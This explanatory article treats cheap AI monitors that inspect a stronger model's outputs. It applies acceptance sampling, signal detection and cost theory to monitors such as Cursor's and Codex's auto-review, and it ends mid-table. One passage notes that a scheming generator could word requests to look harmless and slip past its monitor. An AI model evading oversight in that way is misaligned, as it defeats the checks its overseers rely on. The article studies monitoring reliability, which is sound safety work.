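# How reliable can a cheap monitor be at inspecting a more capable model's outputs?

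## What a cheap monitor does, and the numbers that describe it

In AI safety, a monitor is a model, program or person that inspects the outputs of an AI system, called the generator, and passes or flags each one. A defect is an output that the monitor should flag because it is wrong, harmful or outside what the user asked for. Developers often use a model that is smaller or cheaper to run than the generator as the monitor, and keep a more expensive check, such as a stronger model or a human reviewer, for the outputs it flags. Much of the vocabulary comes from factories, which have relied on quick, fallible inspection for about a century.

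*Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, by Gomes and McPeak, describes how Cursor, a maker of coding tools, monitors its coding agent, a language model that works on software projects by editing files, running commands and calling outside services. Before an action runs, a small model reads it in context and judges whether the user's request justifies it. Whether a command that runs a script is safe can depend on what the script contains, so the monitor can also open files and search the project. When it blocks an action, it returns an explanation, and the agent can often find a safer way to proceed without interrupting the user. Most actions never reach the monitor, because lists of permitted commands or a sandbox (a closed-off environment where commands can do little harm) already cover them. The monitor blocks about 4% of the actions that do reach it.

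### Why the monitor is cheap, and what that costs

The most obvious reason to use a small model is to reduce delay. Cursor's monitor reviews actions before the agent can take them, so each one has to wait for the verdict. But Gomes and McPeak found that models set to reason very little were not always faster, because a model that struggled with the policy or the command could take longer, write more text, and still reach a worse answer.

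The other reason is that agents soon write more code than people can review thoroughly, as *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) observed of work at OpenAI. Asking a person to approve each action does not solve the problem. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 97% of the prompts they see, which suggests that many of them click without reading. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has a monitor named Auto-review. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions, of which 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. The other 720 would each have interrupted a user approving by hand, but they went to the monitor instead, which denied 7. The agent carried on by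 a safer path in 4 of those 7 cases and stopped to ask in the other 3.

Cheaper monitors tend to be less accurate. In the same OpenAI team's tests, more powerful models were better at detecting risk and at working out what the user intended, but the team deployed GPT-5.4 Thinking on a low reasoning setting as their monitor. There are also more basic reasons to doubt a weaker model's ability to inspect a stronger one, because some flaws take as much skill to see as the work took to produce, and a capable generator that was hiding its intentions could word a request to look harmless. The OpenAI team concede this last point and say their monitor does not protect against a scheming model.

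However, checking work is often easier than producing it. Writing a correct change to a program may take a broad search, while one well-chosen test may be enough to show that a proposed change is wrong. The 2025 OpenAI study tested this by giving a code reviewer smaller and smaller reasoning budgets and counting how many known bugs it still found. Even with a small fraction of the reasoning the generator had used, the reviewer found a large share of the serious bugs. But as the budget shrank, detection fell faster on code written by a model than on code written by people. The study is only partial evidence about the capability gap, because the reviewer and generator were the same underlying model with different budgets. It also tested only bugs that an earlier reviewer had raised and people had confirmed, so the count left out any kind of bug that both miss.

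### Error rates and a running example

Four quantities describe a monitor at work. The defect rate, p, is the share of all outputs that are defective before inspection. The catch rate, s, is the share of defects that the monitor flags, and the miss rate, m = 1 − s, is the share of defects that it passes. The false-alarm rate, f, is the share of good outputs that it flags. Machine-learning papers often call s "recall", m the "false-negative rate", and f the "false-positive rate".

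Suppose a generator produces 10,000 outputs, 1% of which are defective, and the monitor misses 20% of the defective outputs and flags 5% of the good ones. The monitor then catches 80 of the 100 defective outputs and also flags 495 of the 9,900 good ones.

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defective | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Good | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 575 | 9,425 | 10,000 |

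Only 80 of the 575 flags, or 14%, are true. This share, which machine-learning papers call precision, is ps / (ps + (1 − p)f). About six in seven flags are wrong, even though the monitor catches 80% of defects and wrongly flags only 5% of good work, because there are 99 good outputs for every defect. Wrongly flagging 5% of the 9,900 good outputs produces 495 false flags, while catching 80% of the 100 defects produces 80 true ones.

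The outgoing defect rate is the share of defects among the outputs that the developer releases after inspection. If the developer withholds everything flagged, the rate is pm / (pm + (1 − p)(1 − f)), which in the example is 20 in 9,425, or 0.21%. If a perfect second check clears the 495 good outputs that were flagged, the rate is 20 in 9,920, or 0.20%. This arrangement is a cascade, in which a cheap check sees every output and a more expensive one sees only those that the first escalates. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a cascade with a fast yes-or-no filter followed by a slower step that reasons. In the example, the more expensive check reads 575 outputs instead of all 10,000, but it never sees the 20 defects that the cheap monitor passed.

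The outgoing defect rate of 0.21% is low partly because 99% of the outputs were good before inspection. The monitor cut the defect rate from 1% to 0.21%, a factor of nearly five. When defects are rare, that factor depends almost entirely on m.

If defects are ten times rarer, so that 10 outputs in 10,000 are defective, the same monitor catches 8 and misses 2. It still flags about 500 good outputs, so only 1.6% of its flags are true, and a reviewer must read more than 60 flagged outputs to find one defect. For half of the flags to be true at this defect rate, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.08%. Overall accuracy is a poor guide here, because a monitor that passed every output would be right 99.9% of the time, while this one, which catches four defects in five, is right about 95% of the time.

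A monitor's catch and false-alarm rates can carry over from a test to real use if the cases are similar in kind, but the share of its flags that are true carries over only if the defect rate is similar too. In the running example, 94% of the monitor's flags would be true on a test set in which half the cases were defects. With the same m and f, 14% would be true at a defect rate of 1%. Defect rates can differ between tests and real use because test sets may include artificial defects. Dangerous actions are so scarce in ordinary use that Gomes and McPeak's team had to generate artificial ones to supplement 6,122 labelled examples from real sessions.

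Screening out harmless outputs first makes a larger share of the monitor's flags correct. In the rarer case, 10 of 10,000 actions are dangerous. If a sandbox safely absorbs 9,280 harmless ones, as in the Codex snapshot, all 10 dangerous actions are among the 720 that the monitor reads. The defect rate at the monitor is then 1.4%, and about 18% of its flags are correct, up from 1.6%. This gain depends on the sandbox absorbing only harmless actions, because the monitor doesn't inspect what happens inside it.

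A published flag rate also doesn't show how many dangerous actions a monitor catches, because it combines true flags with false alarms, as Cursor's 4% does. If 1% of the reviewed actions were dangerous, a monitor that blocked 4% of all reviewed actions might be stopping every dangerous one or none.

### A stricter monitor and a better one

A monitor's rates of missed defects and false alarms are linked. Many monitors in effect score each output for suspicion and flag those above a threshold. Lowering the threshold means fewer missed defects but more false alarms. A better monitor separates defects from good outputs more cleanly, so it can miss fewer defects at the same false-alarm rate.

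Signal detection theory, a statistical account of how an observer tells signals from noise, treats the threshold and the power to discriminate as separate properties, called the criterion and the sensitivity. Embrey (1976) applied the theory to industrial inspectors and studied how to train each property separately. In the theory's simplest form, the suspicion scores of good outputs and of defects follow two bell curves of equal width, and sensitivity is the distance between their peaks in standard deviations. Under that assumption, the monitor in the running example has a sensitivity of about 2.5. The first three rows below use that figure and vary only the threshold. The last row raises the sensitivity to 3.5.

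| Monitor | False-alarm rate | Miss rate | Defects caught, of 100 | Good outputs flagged, of 9,900 | Share of flags that are true |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 1% | 44% | 56 | 99 | 36% |
| Running example | 5% | 20% | 80 | 495 | 14% |
| Strict | 15% | 7% | 93 | 1,485 | 6% |
| Better | 1% | 12% | 88 | 99 | 47% |

Moving from the lenient setting to the strict one catches 37 more defects but raises 1,386 more false alarms. The better monitor misses fewer defects and raises fewer false alarms than the one in the running example, which no change of threshold could achieve. Real scores may not follow curves of equal width. Embrey found that a version of the theory with unequal widths fitted the data in one applied setting.

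A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the catch rate against the false-alarm rate as the threshold changes, which allows a fair comparison between inspectors who differ in strictness. In an early example, *Human and machine performance in an inspection task*, human inspectors and later a prototype machine examined the same 162 metal cylinders. The paper plots the machine's curve for each of four types of fault and compares each inspector's results with those curves. The people did significantly better. A comparison at one threshold could not have ruled out that the machine was just set too strictly or too leniently.

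When the monitor is a language model, written instructions can take the place of a threshold. The OpenAI team moved their code reviewer along the trade-off by changing its guidelines, from reporting only the most critical and certain problems to sharing as many findings as possible. Replacing GPT-5 with GPT-5.1-Codex made the monitor better overall, improving both the catch rate and the share of true flags. The right level of strictness depends on the use. The team accepted a somewhat lower catch rate for the reviewer that engineers see, reasoning that people bypass a noisy tool, but they tolerate many false alarms in the automatic checks that score a model's work during training. However, instructions control strictness less consistently than a numerical threshold does. Cursor's developers ran the same cases repeatedly and found some that the monitor might allow six times and block four,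 usually a sign that the policy was too vague.

### Sampling, and where the theory came from

So far the monitor has read everything, which is full inspection. Under sampled inspection it reads a random sample, and the developer judges the rest by the result. Inspectors usually work in lots, batches that they accept or reject as a whole. A sampling plan (n, c) tells the inspector to examine n items from the lot and accept it if at most c are defective. Dodge and Romig (1941), in *Single Sampling and Double Sampling Inspection Tables*, worked through a lot of 1,000 pieces for a buyer who wanted at most a 10% chance of accepting a lot that was 3% defective. If the factory normally ran at 0.45% defective, the plan that needed the fewest inspections on average was to inspect 170 pieces, accept the lot if no more than 2 were defective, and otherwise inspect all the rest. It averaged 205 inspections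 per lot, about a fifth of the 1,000 needed for full inspection.

Harold Dodge and Harry Romig worked at Bell Telephone Laboratories, the research arm of the American telephone system, which bought equipment in enormous quantities. The guarantee in this example, which caps the chance of accepting a bad lot, dates from 1924. A second guarantee, from 1927, caps the average outgoing defect rate, however poor the incoming product. *A Method of Sampling Inspection* (Dodge and Romig, 1929) gives the aim as protecting the buyer at the least expense. American industry was slow to adopt the method until the Second World War, when the armed forces became a huge buyer. Testing every bullet would have left none to ship, as NIST's *What is Acceptance Sampling?* notes, but testing none risked failures in battle. Dodge and Romig completed sampling tables for Army Ordnance in 1942, and intensive courses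 introduced the tables to the armed forces. According to the textbook chapter *Introduction Historical Background*, postwar work on such tables led to the military standard MIL-STD-105, whose civilian successors are still in use.

The 1941 tables explicitly assume that the inspection itself "never overlooks a defect", so lots that fail the sample and go to full inspection come out with no defects. The monitor in the running example read all 10,000 outputs and still missed 20 defects. By the 1970s researchers were reworking the theory without this assumption. *Statistically and economically based attribute acceptance sampling models with inspection errors* (1974), a doctoral dissertation, cited considerable evidence that most inspection is prone to error, and recalculated the chance of accepting a lot when inspectors sometimes miss defects and sometimes reject good items. *Integrating Human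 Factors Models into Statistical Quality Control* (1978) objected that even the corrected plans usually treated an inspector's error rates as constant, although many studies had found that they varied with the quality of the incoming product, the complexity of the item and the type of fault. *The Role of Visual Inspection in the 21st Century*, by See, Drury and colleagues, put typical error rates for complex inspection tasks at 20% to 30%, and reported that engineers still design inspection procedures as though people would carry them out with perfect accuracy.

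## Statistical theory: what inspector error does to a sampling plan

An operating characteristic curve shows how well a sampling plan separates good lots from bad ones. It plots the probability that the plan accepts a lot against the lot's true defect rate, p. Suppose a developer treats each day's 10,000 outputs as a lot, has a perfect inspector check a random 200, and releases the lot if at most 2 of them are defective. When the sample is a small part of the lot, the number of defects in it follows the binomial distribution, so the probability of acceptance under a plan (n, c) is

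P = the sum, from d = 0 to d = c, of C(n, d) × p^d × (1 − p)^(n − d)

where C(n, d) is the number of ways to choose d items from n. If 1% of the lot is defective, the chances of finding 0, 1 and 2 defects in the sample of 200 are 13.4%, 27.1% and 27.2%, so the developer accepts the lot about 68% of the time. For samples larger than about a tenth of the lot, the exact calculation uses the hypergeometric distribution, which allows for the way each item drawn changes the mix of those left.

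The producer's risk is the probability of rejecting a lot that is good enough to accept, and the consumer's risk is the probability of accepting one that is bad enough to reject. *Attribute Sampling Plans*, a textbook chapter, gives 5% and 10% as the customary values. If the developer regards 0.5% defective as acceptable and 3% as unacceptable, the plan (200, 2) has a producer's risk of 8% and a consumer's risk of 6%. The share of released lots that are bad can differ from the consumer's risk because it also depends on how often bad lots arrive.

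A sampling plan needs a much larger sample when the acceptable and unacceptable defect rates are close together. In the textbook's example, a buyer wants to accept lots of 500 that are 5% defective. Keeping the consumer's risk near 20% takes 51 inspections if the unacceptable rate is 15%, but 226 if it is 8%. Deciding whether to accept a lot can take less work than estimating its defect rate. *On Efficient and Statistical Quality Estimation for Data Annotation* (Klie, Haladjian and colleagues, 2024) applied sampling plans to the labels that people attach to training data. The plans needed up to 50% fewer inspections than confidence intervals did for the same statistical guarantees. The paper's calculations, like the classical ones, assume that the inspector's verdict is correct.

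### The apparent defect rate

An inspector who makes mistakes supplies a count of flags, which can differ a great deal from the count of defects. Of all outputs, a share p are defective, and the inspector flags 1 − m of those. A share 1 − p are good, and the inspector flags f of those. The share of outputs that the inspector flags, known as the apparent defect rate, is therefore

p′ = p(1 − m) + (1 − p)f

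Replacing p with p′ in the binomial sum gives the operating characteristic curve under inspector error. For the monitor in the running example, which misses 20% of defects and flags 5% of good outputs, a lot with 1% defects has an apparent defect rate of 0.8% + 4.95% = 5.75%. A sample of 200 then yields 11.5 flags on average, and the chance of 2 or fewer is 0.06%. Even a lot with no defects yields 10 flags on average, and the plan rejects it 99.8% of the time.

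| True defect rate of the lot | Accepted by a perfect inspector | Accepted by the monitor, counting every flag | Accepted by the monitor, counting only true flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 0.2% | 100% |
| 0.5% | 92% | 0.1% | 95% |
| 1% | 68% | 0.06% | 78% |
| 2% | 24% | 0.02% | 38% |
| 3% | 6% | 0.004% | 14% |

False alarms cause nearly all of this damage, because good outputs outnumber defects by 99 to 1. Eliminating the monitor's misses would raise the apparent defect rate by 0.2 percentage points, while eliminating its false alarms would lower it by 4.95.

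The apparent rate exceeds the true one when (1 − p)f is greater than pm, or equivalently when p is below f / (f + m). Yang and Chang (2014), in *A Study on Overestimating a Given Fraction Defective by an Imperfect Inspector*, proved this for inspectors with constant error rates. For the monitor in the running example, the threshold is 20%, far above the defect rates that most developers would tolerate. The study was prompted by a problem at a Korean manufacturer of backlights for flat screens. Its customer's inspector rejected a whole lot after finding one defective item, and the manufacturer's managers suspected that this inspector always overstated the defect rate. Field trials on lots of known quality used an inspector with an estimated false-alarm rate of 0.86% and a miss rate of 4.5%. At a true rate of 1,000 defects per million, such an inspector would report about 9,500.

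The two kinds of error can also cancel out. In one of Yang and Chang's examples, the true defect rate is 5%. An inspector who flags 0.3% of good items and misses 5.7% of defects reports a rate of exactly 5%, while a better inspector, with error rates of 0.2% and 2.5%, reports slightly more than 5%. A monitor whose flag rate matches the known defect rate may therefore still flag many good outputs and miss many defective ones.

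Plans that accept a lot only if the sample contains no defects are the most exposed to false alarms. Chattinnawat (2013), in *Investigating design of zero acceptance number single sampling plans with inspection errors*, found that error rates of 1% drastically reduce the probability of acceptance. With a sample of 200 and a false-alarm rate of 1%, a flawless lot has only a 13% chance of being accepted. Chattinnawat also found that substituting p′ into the binomial formula somewhat overstates the probability of acceptance under these plans, compared with the exact distribution.

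### Why flags need a second look before they count

A developer could try to allow for false alarms by raising the acceptance number, c. If the monitor is expected to flag 10 good outputs in every 200, perhaps 12 or 13 flags are no cause for concern. But a lot with 1% defects yields on average only 1.5 more flags per 200 than a flawless one, while chance alone moves the count by about 3 in either direction. Telling these two lots apart from flags alone, with a producer's risk of 5% and a consumer's risk of 10%, takes a sample of roughly 7,700 outputs and an acceptance number above 400. It also requires knowing the monitor's false-alarm rate, f, very precisely. If f drifted from 5% to 5.75%, a flawless lot would draw as many flags on average as a lot with 1% defects did before the drift.

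Epidemiologists have the same problem when they try to show that a region is free of a parasite. *Verifying Elimination Programs with a Special Emphasis on Cysticercosis Endpoints* calculates how many positive tests a survey can allow and still give 99% confidence that fewer than 1% of the population are infected. If the test wrongly flags 4% of healthy subjects, a survey of 100 can allow only one positive, and a region with no infection passes just 8.7% of the time. Raising that chance to 93% takes a survey of 7,500, which can allow 325 positives.

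Rechecking the flags takes far less work. If a trusted reviewer reads each flagged output in the sample and discards the false alarms, the apparent defect rate falls to ps, and a flawless lot always passes. The developer can then distinguish a flawless lot from one with 1% defects, at the same consumer's risk, by sampling 287 outputs and accepting the lot only if the reviewer confirms no defects. The reviewer has to read about 15 flagged outputs.

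The monitor still misses some defects, which favours the producer. These misses raise the plan's consumer's risk at 3% defective from 6% to 14% (last column of the table above). If the catch rate s is known, dividing the sample size by s corrects for them. For a monitor that catches 80% of defects, the sample grows from 200 to 250, and the monitor then accepts a lot with 1% defects 68% of the time, as the perfect inspector did.

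### Samples with no defects

The developer often wants to claim that defects are very rare, based on a sample in which nobody found any. Such a sample can show, at a stated level of confidence, that the defect rate is below some limit L, but not that it is zero. If the rate were L, a perfect inspector would find n clean outputs in a row with probability (1 − L)^n, and 95% confidence requires n to be large enough to bring this down to 5%. For a limit of 0.1%, that takes 2,995 clean outputs.

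A monitor with catch rate s reports a defect with probability sL per output, so the condition becomes (1 − sL)^n ≤ 0.05, and n is close to 3 / (sL). The requirement rises to 3,744 outputs at a catch rate of 0.8 and to about 17,600 at a catch rate of 0.17. If the monitor with a catch rate of 0.17 found no defects in 2,995 outputs, that would show only that the defect rate is below about 0.6%.

These figures assume that someone has removed the false alarms. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, the monitor would flag about 187 of 3,744 flawless outputs, and a reviewer would have to clear them all before the developer could claim that the defect rate is below the limit. If the reviewer confirms even one defect, a sample of that size is too small to support the claim. That doesn't prove the rate is above the limit, because a sample will sometimes contain a defect even when the rate is below it. *Coordinated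 surveillance system under the One Health approach for cross‐border pathogens* makes this point about surveys for animal disease.

Veterinary authorities use this formula routinely. *Lumpy skin disease epidemiological report IV* plans surveys to show that countries are free of the cattle disease. It calls for testing 106 herds, and following up any positives, to detect infection in 3.5% of herds with 95% confidence, assuming the blood test catches 80% of cases. The 80% is a judgement based on conflicting measurements. The test caught 83% of cases under experimental conditions, 59% in a preliminary field study in Bulgaria, and 75–80% in later field trials in Serbia and North Macedonia. If the Bulgarian figure were right, 106 herds that all tested negative would give only 89% confidence, and reaching 95% would require 144 herds.

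### When the catch rate is itself uncertain

A monitor's catch rate is always an estimate, usually from a modest number of known defects. If the monitor caught 40 of 50, the natural estimate is 0.8, but a true catch rate as low as 0.66 is consistent with that result. One cautious method divides the permitted 5% chance of error equally between the estimate of the catch rate and the sample of outputs. The developer then plans for a catch rate of 0.66 and needs about 5,600 clean outputs, compared with 3,744 if the catch rate were known to be 0.8. If the same estimate came from catching 8 of 10 defects, the developer would need about 8,300.

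Using the average catch rate doesn't solve the problem. If the catch rate is equally likely to be 0.6 or 1, the average is 0.8, and at that rate a lot at the 0.1% limit would get 3,744 clean verdicts 5% of the time, as intended. But the actual chance is 6.5%, because a catch rate of 0.6 raises the risk by more than a catch rate of 1 lowers it.

Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, build this uncertainty into a test that certifies that a language model's failure rate is below a limit. They have another model judge a large set of outputs, and they estimate the judge's error rates from a small set labelled by people. They convert the limit into a threshold flag rate using the formula for the apparent defect rate, then lower that threshold to allow for chance variation in both sets.

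Suppose their method is applied to the monitor in the running example, with a failure-rate limit of 25%, 10,000 judged outputs and 100 labelled ones, of which 20 are defective. A model that failed exactly 25% of the time would have a flag rate of 23.75%. If the monitor's error rates were known exactly, a flag rate below about 23% would certify the model with 95% confidence. Because the error rates are estimates, the flag rate has to be below 18.9%, which corresponds to a true failure rate of about 18.6%. Collecting more judged outputs would hardly help, since nearly all the uncertainty comes from the 100 labelled ones.

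Feng and colleagues call this loss the "Oracle Gap". In their experiments on toxic comments, hate speech and unsafe responses, using the judge worked better than relying on the human labels alone when the judge was accurate. None of the practical methods they tried, including some that outperformed their own, did as well as a test given the judge's true error rates.

A lower failure-rate limit also requires a better judge. With a limit of 1% and 99 of the 100 labelled outputs good, the same calculation gives a threshold flag rate of about 2%. The monitor flags 5% of good outputs, so even a flawless model would almost certainly fail. People who labelled 299 outputs and found no defects could claim a failure rate below 1% without any monitor. When defects are rare, a monitor's raw flag rate can therefore be less informative than a few hundred careful human verdicts.

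### The outgoing defect rate

Under full inspection, the outgoing defect rate depends on what happens to the flagged outputs. The running example's 0.21% is the rate when the developer withholds them. If the developer instead replaces each one with a good output, the rate is pm, or 0.20%. If the developer replaces them with new, uninspected outputs from the generator, the replacements are defective at rate p, and the outgoing rate is pm + p′p, or 0.26%. Case, Bennett and Schmidt (1975) derived formulas for nine such policies and evaluated each for four pairs of error rates.

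Dodge and Romig's cap on the average outgoing defect rate rests on plans that sample every lot and fully inspect those that fail. Let N be the size of the lot and P the probability that it passes on its sample, given the inspector's errors, and suppose that good outputs replace flagged ones. In a lot that fails, the only remaining defects are those the inspector missed, a share pm. A lot that passes contains those too, or would have if anyone had looked, along with the defects that the inspector would have caught among the N − n outputs left uninspected. The outgoing defect rate is therefore

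p × [m + sP(1 − n/N)]

With a perfect inspector, this reduces to the standard textbook formula, pP(1 − n/N). As incoming quality gets worse, the outgoing rate rises at first, then falls as more lots fail the sample and full inspection removes their defects. Dodge and Romig guaranteed that the outgoing rate would not exceed this peak. If the inspector misses some defects, the peak is no longer a reliable limit, because when nearly every lot fails, P is close to zero and the outgoing rate is close to pm, which keeps rising with p.

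*The effects of inspection error on single sampling plans* (Collins, Case and Bennett, 1973) studied how each kind of inspector error changes acceptance, outgoing quality and the amount of inspection. *Effect of Inspection Errors on the Performance of Inspection Plans* (Khan and Duffuaa, 2002) reproduces an example from that paper, in which an inspector samples 150 items from a lot of 4,000 and accepts the lot if at most 5 appear defective. The figures below come from applying the formula above to that plan, using the example's four pairs of error rates.

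| Inspector | Lots accepted on the sample, at 3% incoming defects | Outgoing defect rate, at 3% incoming | Average items inspected per lot, at 3% incoming | Outgoing defect rate, at 10% incoming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 70% | 2.0% | 1,289 | 0.02% |
| 1% false alarms | 45% | 1.3% | 2,268 | 0.01% |
| 15% misses | 81% | 2.4% | 866 | 1.6% |
| Both errors | 57% | 1.8% | 1,821 | 1.5% |

False alarms improve outgoing quality because more lots fail and get full inspection, but this adds nearly a thousand inspections per lot. Misses do the reverse, letting more defects out and making the inspectors' workload look lighter. When both errors occur and 3% of incoming items are defective, the outgoing defect rate is slightly lower than a perfect inspector's, so a manager who watched only that figure might think the inspection was sound. But when 10% of incoming items are defective, the outgoing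 rate is 1.5%, compared with 0.02% for a perfect inspector.

The monitor in the running example is an extreme case. Under the plan (200, 2), with lots of 10,000 that are 1% defective, it fails almost every lot and inspects an average of 9,994 outputs per lot. The outgoing defect rate is 0.20%, the same as under full inspection, so sampling saves almost no inspection. If a reviewer clears the false alarms in the sample, 78% of lots pass, the average number inspected falls to about 2,300, and the outgoing defect rate rises to 0.81%. The better option depends on how much inspection costs and how much harm a missed defect does.

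A later inspection may catch defects that an earlier one missed. Chattinnawat (2011), in *Analysis of Inspection System based on Zero Acceptance Plans with Inspection Errors*, simulated a supplier of hard-disk parts whose customer was rejecting more than a third of its lots. Under one plan, raising the miss rate at the factory's final inspection from zero to 25% increased the share of lots that passed there from 50% to 61%, but cut the share that the customer then accepted from 63% to 56%. Under the supplier's actual plan, a miss rate of 20% gave a customer acceptance rate of 65.8%, close to the recorded 64.7%. Chattinnawat took this as a sign that the factory's inspectors were missing far more defects than managers had supposed. The inference depends on the defect rates assumed for each stage of production, but the customer's records do provide information about misses that the factory's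 own pass rate cannot.

### Several inspectors on the same sample

Some manufacturers have several people inspect the same items independently. *Characteristic Curves for Multiple-Inspector Sampling Plans with Inspection Errors* (Maisano, Ferrara and Franceschini, 2025) works out operating characteristic curves for this arrangement. It compares a majority rule, under which an item passes if most inspectors pass it, with a unanimity rule, under which all of them must pass it.

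The example is a fashion house that receives garments in lots of 15, inspects 3, and accepts the lot if at most 1 is defective. Five invented inspectors range from an expert to a novice. In the middle of three scenarios, their false-alarm rates run from 6% to 30% and their miss rates from 5.5% to 44.5%. Combining these error rates under each rule shows why the results differ so much.

| | False-alarm rate | Miss rate | Flawless lots accepted |
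|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the five inspectors | 19% | 23.5% | – |
| Majority rule | 4.3% | 6.7% | 99.5% |
| Unanimity rule | 66% | 0.02% | 26% |

Under unanimity, a single mistaken objection fails a good garment, so false alarms accumulate across the five inspectors. A majority verdict is wrong only if at least three inspectors make the same mistake about the same garment, and the curve stays close to that of a perfect inspector. Maisano and colleagues found it made little difference whether the inspectors combined their verdicts on each garment or each judged the whole lot and then voted. They recommend unanimity only where error rates are very low and extreme caution is desirable.

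The majority rule has a miss rate of 6.7%, worse than the best of the five inspectors alone, at 5.5%. In the harshest scenario, where two inspectors miss more than 80% of defects, part of the curve slopes upward, so some worse lots are more likely to pass than better ones. The calculation also assumes that the inspectors err independently. Maisano and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption would fail if inspectors tended to misjudge the same type of flaw.

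### Error rates that shift or cluster

These formulas assume that error rates are constant as well as known. *Integrating Human Factors Models into Statistical Quality Control* had already objected that inspectors' error rates vary with the quality of what they inspect. *Signal detection for human error correction in quality control* (1995) models this variation by assigning each inspector a "lability" from 0, for error rates that never change, to 1, for error rates that respond to the defect rate and the costs of mistakes as signal detection theory prescribes. It concludes that an inspector who adjusts properly can compensate for some of the potential errors.

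This kind of adjustment can also undermine a sampling plan that assumes fixed error rates. In signal detection theory, an observer who expects fewer defects demands stronger evidence before flagging one, so false alarms fall and misses rise. Suppose that, as defects became rarer, the monitor in the running example moved to the lenient setting described earlier, with a false-alarm rate of 1% and a miss rate of 44%. A developer who still assumed a catch rate of 0.8 and collected 3,744 clean outputs would believe they had 95% confidence that the defect rate was below 0.1%, when they actually had 88%.

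The formulas also assume that the monitor's mistakes on different outputs are independent. A catch rate of 0.8 might mean that the monitor has an 80% chance of catching any given defect, or that it always catches four equally common kinds of defect and never catches a fifth. If every lot contained a mixture of all five kinds, the distinction would hardly matter. But if a single fault in the generator produced all the defects in a lot, there would be a one-in-five chance that the monitor would miss them all. A lot at the 0.1% limit would then get 3,744 clean verdicts 22% of the time, instead of the 5% given by the formula, and no larger sample would bring that figure below 20%.

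## Cost theory: inspecting everything, a sample or nothing

Whether inspection is worth doing depends on its cost, the cost of the defects it would stop, and the inspector's error rates. The best-known rule for weighing these costs comes from the statistician W. Edwards Deming. In *Calidad, productividad y competitividad*, the Spanish edition of *Out of the Crisis*, he considers a factory that can either test each part on arrival or send it straight to the production line.

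### Deming's criterion

Let k1 be the cost of inspecting one item and k2 the extra cost if a defective item gets through. SPC for Excel's *Inspecting Supplier Material* (2005) lists four assumptions behind the rule. The factory is deciding about a single kind of part, it tests the finished product before shipping, it has spare parts to replace bad ones, and a product fails the final test if and only if the part is defective. Inspecting an item then costs k1, and not inspecting it costs pk2 on average. The factory has to replace a defective part either way, so that cost cancels out. Inspection is cheaper when

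p > k1/k2

and this ratio is the break-even defect rate.

In one of Deming's examples, a television manufacturer tested every incoming circuit, at 30 cents each, and found one or two defects in 10,000. Replacing a bad circuit at the end of the line cost $30, so the break-even rate was 1%, far above the actual rate. Testing wasted nearly 30 cents per circuit. Each set had 60 circuits, so the waste came to almost 10% of the set's manufacturing cost. In another example, a bank could check a transaction for 25 cents or correct an error later for $500. The break-even rate was 1 in 2,000 and the error rate was at least 1 in 1,000, so by the rule it was cheaper to check everything.

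If the monitor in the running example costs $0.001 per output and an escaped defect costs $10, the break-even defect rate is 0.01%. At a 1% defect rate, releasing 10,000 outputs unchecked costs $1,000 in escaped defects, while a perfect monitor would catch all 100 defects for $10.

### Why a stable, known defect rate leaves no room for sampling

If the inspector checks a random fraction g of the outputs and the developer releases the rest, the average cost per output is

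g × k1 + (1 − g) × p × k2

As g rises from 0 to 1, this cost changes linearly from pk2 to k1, so it is lowest when either every output is checked or none is.

A sampling plan also uses the sample to decide what to do with the rest of the lot, but the sample contains no information about the rest when every output has the same independent chance of being defective. Deming demonstrates this by filling each lot from a container of red and white balls in which the proportion of red never changes. Lots with 17 red balls in the sample have, on average, as many red balls in the remainder as lots with none in the sample. Using the samples to choose lots for full inspection is therefore no better than choosing them at random.

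This doesn't contradict the operating characteristic curves in the previous section, which compare lots from processes with different defect rates. If the process never changes, lots with good and bad samples differ only by luck. The usual rule can even be backwards. Deming cites an example by the statistician I. D. Hill in which 20 machines each contribute one item in turn, and one machine makes only defective items while the others make none. Every lot of complete rounds is exactly 5% defective, so the more defects the sample contains, the fewer there are in the rest of the lot.

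The all-or-none result holds for a much wider class of inspection plans, and even for fallible inspectors if their errors are independent. It requires that outputs be independent and statistically alike, and that the total cost be the sum of separate costs for each output. The verdict on one output then doesn't change the odds for the next, so the developer faces the same choice each time and should make it the same way. The result can fail if costs interact, for instance because reviewers have limited hours, or if the verdict on one output changes the odds for others.

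Deming used the rule to attack the military sampling standard, MIL-STD-105D. In one case, testing a subassembly cost $24, replacing a defective one at final inspection cost $780, and 2% were defective. That was below the break-even rate of 3.1%, so the cheapest policy was not to inspect. By the formula above, not inspecting costs $15.60 per item and even full inspection costs only $24, about 54% more, so Deming overstates the waste when he claims that the standard's plan would double the minimum cost.

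### Adding inspector error

A fallible monitor still lets through a share pm of outputs as defects, and it also flags a share (1 − p)f that are good. Let r be the cost of a false alarm, which might be a reviewer's time, a delay or a good output thrown away. The average cost per output with the monitor is k1 + pmk2 + (1 − p)fr, compared with pk2 without it. The monitor pays for itself when

psk2 > k1 + (1 − p)fr

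Defects that the monitor misses cost the same whether or not it runs, so it saves money only on the ones it catches. In Deming's bank example, a checker may find only half of the errors, or two-thirds at best. If the checker finds half and the error rate is 1 in 1,000, checking both costs and saves 25 cents per transaction, so any false alarms would make it a loss.

If a false alarm costs $0.10, the break-even defect rate for the running example rises from 0.01% to about 0.075%. Most of the increase comes from false alarms.

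| Monitor | Break-even defect rate |
|---|---|
| No errors | 0.010% |
| 20% misses only | 0.0125% |
| 5% false alarms only | 0.060% |
| Both | 0.075% |

Near the break-even rate, almost every output is good, so false alarms cost about half a cent per output, five times what the monitor costs to run. Making the monitor cheaper to run would therefore barely lower the break-even rate, which would be about 0.06% even if the monitor were free.

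A stricter or more lenient threshold also changes the result. The next table gives the total cost per 10,000 outputs, including the cost of escaped defects, for the four monitors compared in the first section.

| Monitor | Break-even defect rate | Cost at 1% defects | Cost at 0.1% | Cost at 0.05% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | $1,000 | $100 | $50 |
| Lenient (1% false alarms, 44% misses) | 0.036% | $460 | $64 | $42 |
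| Running example (5%, 20%) | 0.075% | $260 | $80 | $70 |
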